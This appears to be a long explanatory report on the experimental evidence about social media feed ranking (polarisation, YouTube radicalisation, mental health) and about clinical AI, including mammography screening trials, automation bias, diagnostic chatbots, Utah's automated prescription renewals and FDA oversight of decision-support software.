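*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the normal ranking of posts on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Three came from a competition among researchers. A browser extension applied one of the five, or the normal ranking, to the feeds of each of 9,386 American participants.

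Taken together, the five methods reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Two methods had statistically significant effects individually, each a little above 0.04 standard deviations. One promoted thoughtful posts and demoted hostile ones, and the other added news from a politically varied list of reliable sources.

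The effect is so small that the result needs some caution. The researchers found significant changes in three of the ten main outcomes they tested, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, but the researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

The effects on time were small too. Participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. X's own ranking was therefore not maximising the time these users spent on the site.

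Stray and colleagues expect the benefit would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and publishers would then adapt what they post. Outside researchers cannot test this by changing a few thousand feeds.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, those that came close to breaking its rules or misinformed people in harmful ways. That December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when it recommended them from channels they did not subscribe to. If that is right, recommendations had previously brought those videos a substantial audience, but the figure doesn't show how many viewers were radicalised.

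The best studies examined YouTube after this change. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined surveys with browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist and similar channels. They often subscribed to these channels or arrived through links on other websites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels.

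This study tracked real viewers without changing their recommendations, so it could not fully separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the viewers' own preferences. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated the two with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). Four accounts first watched the same videos, in the same order, as a real user. One then kept watching what that user had watched. The other three ignored the user's later choices. One picked the top video in the sidebar, another picked a random sidebar video, and the third picked a random video from the home page.

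On average, the three accounts that followed recommendations ended up with fewer partisan videos than the real user chose, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan material. When an account switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting its partisan history after about 30 videos. On this evidence, users' own choices drove them towards partisan videos more than YouTube's recommendations did.

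*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used automated accounts with invented watch histories and found that recommendations drifted slightly towards the political extremes as the accounts followed them. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the average recommendation went from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing. The share of recommendations from conspiracy, far-right and other problematic channels also rose, but never exceeded 2.5%.

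Audits measure which videos YouTube recommends. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested whether recommendations change people's opinions, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Participants used a copy of YouTube that offered four videos at a time. For some, three of the four shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. The slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' views after up to five videos. Because participants watched in a single session, the experiments can't rule out a slow change over months.

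The claim that YouTube leads ordinary viewers step by step into extremism is probably wrong for the period since 2019. Whether it was true before then is unresolved, because researchers can no longer experiment on the old system. A few people with extreme views still get a steady supply of extremist videos from channels they subscribe to, but this is more because YouTube hosts the videos than because of how it ranks them.

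### Young people's mental health

Experiments on mental health have mostly tested whether people feel better when they use social media less or not at all. These experiments don't show whether ranking itself harms people, because someone who leaves Instagram also loses the photographs and the messages from friends.

Some of the strongest evidence of harm comes from a time before ranked feeds. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students whose colleges already had Facebook with students whose colleges did not have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Engagement ranking can't have been the cause, because Facebook had no central feed for nearly all of that time. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that students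 compared themselves unfavourably with others.

Later experiments paid people to stop using social media. Before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues had some of about 35,000 users deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and others for only one week. Emotional state improved more in the six-week groups than in the one-week groups, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram benefit appeared mainly among women under 25, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports another deactivation experiment, in which using Facebook made people feel worse but taught them more about politics.

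By contrast, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in a 2024 review and found an average effect on mental health indistinguishable from zero. Many of the experiments were small or lasted only days. People also know when they have given up social media, and may report feeling better because they expect to. This problem also affects the experiments that found a benefit, but not the study of Facebook's early spread, because its students were answering a general health survey.

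Using social media therefore seems more likely to cause a small average harm than none, at least among young adults. There is much less evidence on children. Even if the average harm is small, a few people could be seriously harmed, such as girls who already dislike their bodies.

None of this isolates the effect of ranking. The ranking experiments described above studied adults, and neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found an effect on well-being. But ranking could still do harm by keeping people online longer. If leaving Facebook altogether improves mood by 0.06 standard deviations, and the effect is proportional to the time cut, a newest-first feed that cut time by a fifth would improve mood by about 0.012 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take an experiment with more than 200,000 participants, which a platform could easily run but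 outside researchers could not.

### What a newest-first feed would cost

The 21% fall in time gives a rough estimate of what engagement ranking is worth to a company. Each 1% of users' time is worth about $630 million a quarter to Meta if nothing else changes, so losing 21% would cost it about $13 billion a quarter. If scarcer advertising space raised ad prices by half a per cent for each 1% fall in time, the loss would be about $7 billion a quarter.

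The real figure could be outside this range. Participants were unusually heavy users, and the effect may differ between Facebook and Instagram. Meta's feeds now contain many more videos from strangers than they did in 2020, and a feed limited to followed accounts would remove these. If everyone switched at once, people might post less because fewer friends would see and react to their posts. Some users would move to rivals that still ranked their feeds.

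Even the low estimate is far more than most harms would cost Meta in fines or lost users, and the experiments don't show that users would gain much in return. A newest-first feed had no detectable effect on polarisation and showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. Meta therefore has a good argument against abandoning ranking, but that argument doesn't apply to changing what the ranking rewards, which reduced time on Facebook by only 22 seconds per user a day in the experiment by Stray and colleagues.

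### How strong the evidence is for each harm

Almost all of these experiments took place in the United States. None tested a ranking system in a country close to mass violence, as Myanmar was in 2017, where even a small effect could have mattered much more.

| Possible harm | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking shows people more hostile political posts | Well supported for Twitter in 2023; Facebook's ranking also showed more uncivil posts than a newest-first feed |
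| Ranking makes people dislike the other party | Mixed: demoting hostile posts helps slightly, but turning ranking on or off had no detectable effect |
| Ranking shifts political opinions | Supported by one good experiment, on X |
| YouTube's recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers | Evidence mostly against it since 2019; unresolved for earlier years |
| Using social media worsens mental health | Mixed, with a small average harm more likely than none |
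| Ranking worsens teenagers' mental health | Untested by a published randomised experiment |
| Ranking contributes to ethnic violence | Untested by experiment |

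## 2022 to 2026: Image-reading AI and chatbots in diagnosis

Diagnostic AI is easier to test than a recommendation algorithm because doctors usually find out later whether a patient was ill. The strongest results so far are for software that helps radiologists read breast scans. The evidence on chatbots is more mixed, and their results depend heavily on who uses them.

Doctors make enough diagnostic errors to leave a lot of room for improvement. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of American adults seen outside hospital, or 12 million people, each year. A separate estimate is that these errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year.

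### Which scans need a second reader

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two radiologists. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI.

The software, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, as the older mammography software did. A radiologist still decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

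The final results appeared in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the trial's earlier results on detection and workload:

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
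| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' readings | 44% fewer | n/a |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial was designed to test whether AI raised their number by more than 20%. Their number fell by 12% with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. AI therefore passed narrowly, but the fall could be due to chance.

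AI found about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women at screening, but there were only about 21 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other extra cancers must be ones that standard reading would have found at a later screening, or ones that would never have made the woman ill. Earlier detection may save lives in the first group, but women in the second are overdiagnosed and get treatment that does only harm. The rise in sensitivity doesn't show how many cancers belong to each group, because the trial counted every cancer found at screening as a success.

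*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

AI caused few extra false alarms. Among the first 80,033 women in MASAI, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, or about two extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The test of older software described earlier implied roughly 140 extra recalls per extra cancer. Software has improved since then. The older software also marked nearly every scan, while MASAI used the AI's score mainly to direct radiologists' time.

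### What the saved readings are worth

Having two radiologists read each of 100,000 mammograms takes 200,000 readings, so a 44% cut saves 88,000. At 50 readings an hour, that is 1,760 hours, or about a year's work for one radiologist. The 44% cut also implies that only about 12% of scans in the AI group went to a second reader.

Many screening programmes badly need this time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists in programmes that require two independent readings, such as Germany's. The workload will probably grow, because recent guidelines also recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies. MASAI compared AI with a fully staffed service, but a programme that can't hire enough radiologists may have to choose between AI and longer waits.

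MASAI did not test whether AI makes a single radiologist better, which is what American clinics with one reader would need to know.

Newer versions of the software may sort scans better. On Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. With the newer version, fewer of these cancers would depend on a single radiologist. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the update would not send more of those to a second radiologist.

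### When the software is wrong

MASAI measured how well radiologists and software performed together on tens of thousands of ordinary scans. Smaller experiments have tested what happens when the software is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with a fictitious AI product, described earlier, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, little better than beginners.

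Radiologists can also miss a cancer because the AI didn't flag it. In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of scans with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The researchers had chosen the scans to include many AI errors, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in a clinic. But it does show the main danger in MASAI's design, in which only one radiologist reads scans with low AI scores. Any such misses in MASAI were too rare to raise the interval cancer rate noticeably.

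People also follow bad advice from other people. In one experiment, doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled for some as coming from an AI and for others as coming from a human expert. It reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. A junior doctor who asks a senior colleague faces the same risk, which two radiologists avoid by reading a scan independently.

A common proposal is to make the software explain itself, so that doctors can spot a bad recommendation. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model, and some from one the researchers deliberately biased. One biased version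 tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations were coloured patches on the chest X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. The biased model's patches often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, but clinicians still followed its advice. The 2.2 points that the explanations appeared to recover could easily be due to chance.

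On these figures, a biased model does about four times as much harm as a sound one does good. The gains and losses would roughly cancel out if clinicians used the biased model for one patient in five and the sound one for the rest. Real faults are often subtler than the ones Jabbour's team built in, which could make them less damaging or harder to notice.

Training doctors to use AI does not reliably stop its errors from misleading them. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with help from a chatbot. Some received chatbot advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

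Having a doctor check every output is therefore a weak safeguard against errors the doctor can't easily recognise. This is less of a problem when a trial like MASAI has tested the AI and doctors together, because the results already include the mistakes that people failed to correct.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Relying on AI could also make doctors worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the video as the doctor watches.

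The software helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The gain in the first trial came mostly from small adenomas, and neither trial lasted long enough to show whether fewer patients developed cancer.

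In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. If the difference is real, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctor would previously have found.

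The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and critics offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that colonoscopies had increased from 795 to 1,382 after the change. Doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn.

Another figure from the study supports the critics. After the change, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, down from 28.4% without it before the change. Since the trials found that AI raises detection, one likely reason is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences such as age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the patients.

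Even if the whole six-point loss is real, clinics may still have reason to keep the software. The gains measured in the two trials would outweigh the loss at a clinic that used the AI for more than about 30% to 40% of its colonoscopies. Patients would be worse off if a clinic trained its doctors to depend on the software and then used it only occasionally, or if the software often failed.

### Chatbots as advisers to doctors

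A radiologist can easily check a mark on a scan by looking at the same spot, but a chatbot may offer a complete diagnosis, which can take as much thought to check as to reach independently. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2023, along with their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 gave that group a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. The results were consistent with GPT-4 doing anything from lowering scores by 4 points to raising them by 8.

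GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The doctors who could consult it mostly failed to benefit from its better answers, much like the counsellors and clinicians who overruled accurate formulas decades earlier. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why. The model received written descriptions of imaginary patients, with the relevant facts already selected. In a hospital, someone would still have to examine the patient and choose those facts, so the result does not show that hospitals should let the model decide alone.

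The same group found a clearer benefit when it tested decisions about treatment and follow-up. In that trial of 92 doctors, published in 2025, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking for longer.

The largest test with real patients took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that used the 2024 model GPT-4o. The tool checked clinicians' notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, but clinicians still made the decisions. Green meant the tool had found no problem, and red meant the clinician should look at its advice before continuing.

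The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025, with some clinicians randomly assigned to have the tool. Independent doctors reviewed the records of several thousand visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Penda's managers had also coached clinicians to pay attention to the red signals, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit.

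These are good results, and the comparison was realistic, because the other clinicians worked in the same clinics at the same time. But the reviewers judged written records, and clinicians with the tool may have written fuller notes. When Penda contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI also helped run the study of its own product.

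All these trials used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones do much better when tested on their own. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations graded against criteria written by doctors, GPT-4o scored 32%, while o3, released in April 2025, scored 60%. But GPT-4 already outscored the doctors in Goh's first trial, so a more accurate model might not have helped them unless they also followed its advice more often.

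### Chatbots as advisers to patients

Members of the public have even more trouble getting good answers. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

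When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than people without the chatbots.

Much of the loss occurred in the conversation. Participants left out important symptoms, and when a chatbot mentioned several conditions, they did not always pick the right one. A newer model could hardly improve on 94.9%, but it might ask better questions and give a clearer answer. The study didn't test today's models, so it can't show whether they do. It also used invented illnesses, and people may describe their own pain more carefully than symptoms they have just read about.

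These participants' choices were not measurably worse with the chatbots than with an ordinary search. The danger is greater if people trust a chatbot that tells them to wait when they need an ambulance. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for medical questions. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations that changed details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. In 52% of the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than doctors had judged necessary. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two.

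It recognised more obvious emergencies, such as a typical stroke. The test also required an answer from a single message, whereas a person could answer follow-up questions or report getting worse. The researchers tested one product shortly after its launch, and OpenAI updates its models often, so the 52% figure may no longer apply.

The test had no comparison group of patients deciding without a chatbot. Without one, some people would have gone to hospital and others would have stayed at home, so the harm depends on how the chatbot changes those decisions. A tool that recognises half of difficult emergencies may help someone who has no doctor to call at two in the morning, but a person who was about to call an ambulance could die if the tool persuades them not to.

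### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In Utah, Doctronic's software may eventually renew prescriptions with nobody reviewing the request first, whereas a chatbot that gives advice leaves the patient to decide what to do. The company was able to start a trial in January 2026 because Utah lets a state office suspend certain rules for companies testing new technology. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as it keeps to its contract.

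A patient pays $4, chooses a medicine from the approved list and answers questions about their health. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the request to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the pharmacy receives them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). They will check the next 1,000 after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually they will check only a random sample.

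The trial was still in its first phase seven months after it began, so the published results provide little evidence of how the software performs without supervision. In the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported the renewal 97% of the time. Doctronic has publicised the 97% figure, which is generous because a renewal that one doctor questioned counts as correct if another accepts it.

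Doctors thought the software was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare, and Doctronic said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would make the service more convenient, but it would also make the early safety results less relevant.

Data for January to September are less favourable. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter. Some of the others may have been for medicines not on the list, and some patients may have given up. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The published figures don't include the total number of renewals reviewed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state.

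Doctronic reports no adverse events. If there were none in 600 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200, assuming the company heard about every case. About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

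The software's main weakness is that it may lack information about changes in the patient's health since the original prescription. The pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not blood tests, blood pressure or a recent diagnosis of kidney disease. The software is supposed to pass difficult cases to a doctor, but a group of researchers noted in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not receive.

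The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) answers that ordinary prescription renewals are often no better informed than the software's. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent results. Utah pharmacists can already supply 30 days of many medicines in an emergency without the prescriber's permission, and online doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care doctor, so some would run out of medicine without the software.

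This is a good argument against comparing the software with an ideal doctor, but the memorandum gives no error rate for any of these human alternatives. It also acknowledges that recent test results matter most for long-term illnesses, the kind the trial covers. The memorandum says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine that requires blood tests, and the memorandum proposes making Doctronic obtain test results before renewing certain blood thinners and a diuretic.

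Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication properly. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since cost, side effects and forgetfulness also keep people from taking their medication. To show a benefit, the trial would have to find that its patients take their medicine more regularly than similar patients who use a clinic.

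In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the trial immediately. Speaking for himself, its chairman, Alan Smith, told Perrone (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that board members had learned about the trial from the news. He was particularly worried about blood thinners, which can be dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer. Supporters of AI prescribing reply that doctors are protecting their income, which is a real interest but doesn't refute Smith's point about ulcers.

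The state kept the trial going, but set up a working group with the board and removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. It has since expanded the wider programme. In October it authorised an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiments.

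Doctronic has earned less than $10,000 from the trial directly, even if every one of the 2,317 requests brought in $4. It stands to gain a record it can show to other states, and the future its co-founder Adam Oskowitz imagines, in which each doctor could look after thousands more patients.

### A sepsis alert and a dialysis patient

Individual incidents can show how delegation goes wrong, which averages can't. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. A few years earlier, an elderly woman had arrived at the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. The nurse in charge told Hart to start fluids through a drip, as hospital protocol required.

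Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing. Her body might not have been able to get rid of the extra fluid, which could have filled her lungs. He refused to give it, but was told to go ahead because of the alert. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

The alert may have been correct, since the woman could have had sepsis as well as kidney failure. The problem was that the hospital had attached a standard treatment to the alert, which made that treatment the default. A nurse who suspected sepsis without the software might have started the same protocol. This account is Hart's, and the hospital would not discuss the case, saying only that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it.

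Other hospitals have stopped using tools that didn't help. UC Davis Health in California tried a chest sensor called BioButton on a cancer ward for about a year. It tracked patients' heart rate, temperature and breathing, but nurse Melissa Beebe found its alerts vague and said nurses noticed the sickest patients sooner. The hospital decided not to adopt the sensor because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Because the hospital already had those monitors, it didn't need a replacement for the sensor.

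### Why incident counts don't give a rate

Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions and injuries to the FDA. In February 2026 Reuters examined these reports for TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before TruDi's maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025 the agency had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other problems, and at least ten people had been injured.

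The rise is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI made the system more dangerous. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × chance of a problem per use × share of problems reported

Suppose a device has 100 reports. If surgeons used it 1 million times and reported 1% of problems, there were 10,000 problems, or 1 in 100 uses. If they used it 10 million times and reported half of the problems, there were 200, or 1 in 50,000 uses. The FDA's reports aren't enough to determine which is closer to the truth. Sales of TruDi may have grown after 2021, and surgeons may have become more willing to report problems once they knew it used AI.

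Many of the reports are also unconfirmed. The company that now owns TruDi said the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. Surgeons injured patients in sinus operations long before navigation systems existed, so even an exact injury rate would need to be compared with the rate for similar operations without AI.

Missed diagnoses are the problems least likely to be reported. A nurse notices a dangerous order for fluids, but nobody gets an alert when software fails to mark a cancer. The patient may find out about the cancer two years later, and she and her doctor may never learn that the software had given her scan a low score.

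## 2024 to 2026: Who checks clinical AI and who is liable for its errors

Missed diagnoses rarely appear in incident reports, so patients depend on somebody testing clinical software before and after a hospital starts using it. In the United States, the FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. Congress narrowed that category in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that advises doctors.

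The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption's four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must advise a health professional, not a patient. It must also let that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

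Software that reads mammograms or retinas therefore needs FDA review, while software that matches a patient's diagnosis to published treatment guidelines usually doesn't. A small change can move a product from one group to the other, as these examples from the FDA's text show, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if the software | The rules apply if the software |
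|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report and a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the scan itself |
| Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
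| Recommends a surgeon or simpler treatment for long-term back pain | Does so for back pain after an accident |

The FDA is stricter about software for urgent decisions because of automation bias. It reasons that a doctor who has to act at once has no time to check the software's advice. By this reasoning, a sepsis alert needs FDA review. Yet hospitals had used Epic's sepsis alert for years before April 2026, when the FDA cleared a device whose maker calls it the first continuous sepsis monitor.

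For less urgent decisions, the exemption assumes that doctors will check the advice when they can and notice when it's wrong. The experiments with planted errors described earlier cast doubt on this, since clinicians followed bad advice even in written cases where no patient was waiting.

### The January 2026 changes

Until January 2026, the FDA wanted exempt software to offer doctors a list of options. Software that gave a single answer could be regulated as a device, even if only one answer made medical sense. Under the new guidance, the FDA won't enforce its rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

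The change is reasonable because adding poor options to a list would not make patients safer. But a doctor can accept a single recommendation without having to choose, as they would from a list, so the software's output is more likely to become the default.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington thinks it keeps most of the earlier policy, and notes that the FDA still hasn't explained how it will treat newer products such as chatbots for doctors or AI-generated prescription renewals. Hospitals are adopting generative AI anyway. In 2024, 31.5% of them already used it inside their records software and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

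### The evidence behind the software

The FDA can clear software without evidence that it improves patients' health. Most AI devices reach the market because their makers show that they are broadly equivalent to a device already on sale, which rarely requires a trial to test whether patients do better. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammography long before large studies found that it didn't improve accuracy. Even the trial of IDx-DR measured how well the software detected eye disease, not whether fewer people lost their sight.

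Reuters' investigation of the TruDi surgical system, described earlier, cited research that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. The early recalls suggest that ordinary use exposed problems that testing had missed. However, a recall can mean anything from a software update to a withdrawal from sale, so the number of recalls doesn't measure injuries.

Hospitals also depend on what developers tell them. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* describes a 2021 study that compared the documentation for 12 Epic models with 15 sets of expert guidelines. Most of the documents covered the basics, such as a model's purpose and training data, but they met barely 40% of the 220 recommendations in the guidelines. Only a third of the models had test results from outside the setting that supplied the training data. Almost none of the documents weighed the benefit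 of correct warnings against the harm of false alarms, a comparison that hospitals need to choose an alert threshold.

### Which hospitals test their own software

A hospital can fill some of these gaps by testing a model on its own patients. In 2024, 71% of non-federal general hospitals in the US used predictive models built into their records software, up from 66% in 2023, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), a brief from ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health technology. The most common use was predicting how ill inpatients would become.

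Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. They found that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those users, 61% had tested a model for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested one for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. About a quarter of all the hospitals therefore used predictive models without having tested their accuracy locally.

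Hospitals were least likely to test models if they had thin profit margins, were outside a larger hospital group or hadn't built any models of their own. They were also less likely to test models for billing or outpatient follow-up than models that predict risks for inpatients. The researchers suggest that hospitals may wrongly see administrative software as less risky, according to a passage quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Administrative and clinical software can be hard to separate, since the score that passed over sicker Black patients used insurance bills to determine who got extra care.

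The federal brief gives higher figures for 2024, when 82% of hospitals using predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 74% for bias, according to HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains*. Some of the difference may be real progress, but Nong's team counted only tests on a hospital's own data, and the federal figures may include other kinds of evaluation. Both sets rely on hospitals' own reports, which don't show how thorough the tests were.

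Independent hospitals test this software less than hospitals in a group do, but they also use it less. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals had predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals in a group. A group can also spread the cost of one evaluation over many sites.

Small hospitals have too few cases to measure an alert's accuracy precisely, and money alone won't solve that. Suppose sepsis develops in 7% of hospital stays and an alert catches a third of the cases. A hospital with 5,000 stays a year would have 350 cases, enough to estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points. With 500 stays and 35 cases, the margin would be about 16 points, so the hospital couldn't tell an alert that catches 20% of cases from one that catches 45%. Testing for bias would divide those 35 patients into even smaller groups. Small hospitals would have to pool their data or rely on results from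 similar hospitals.

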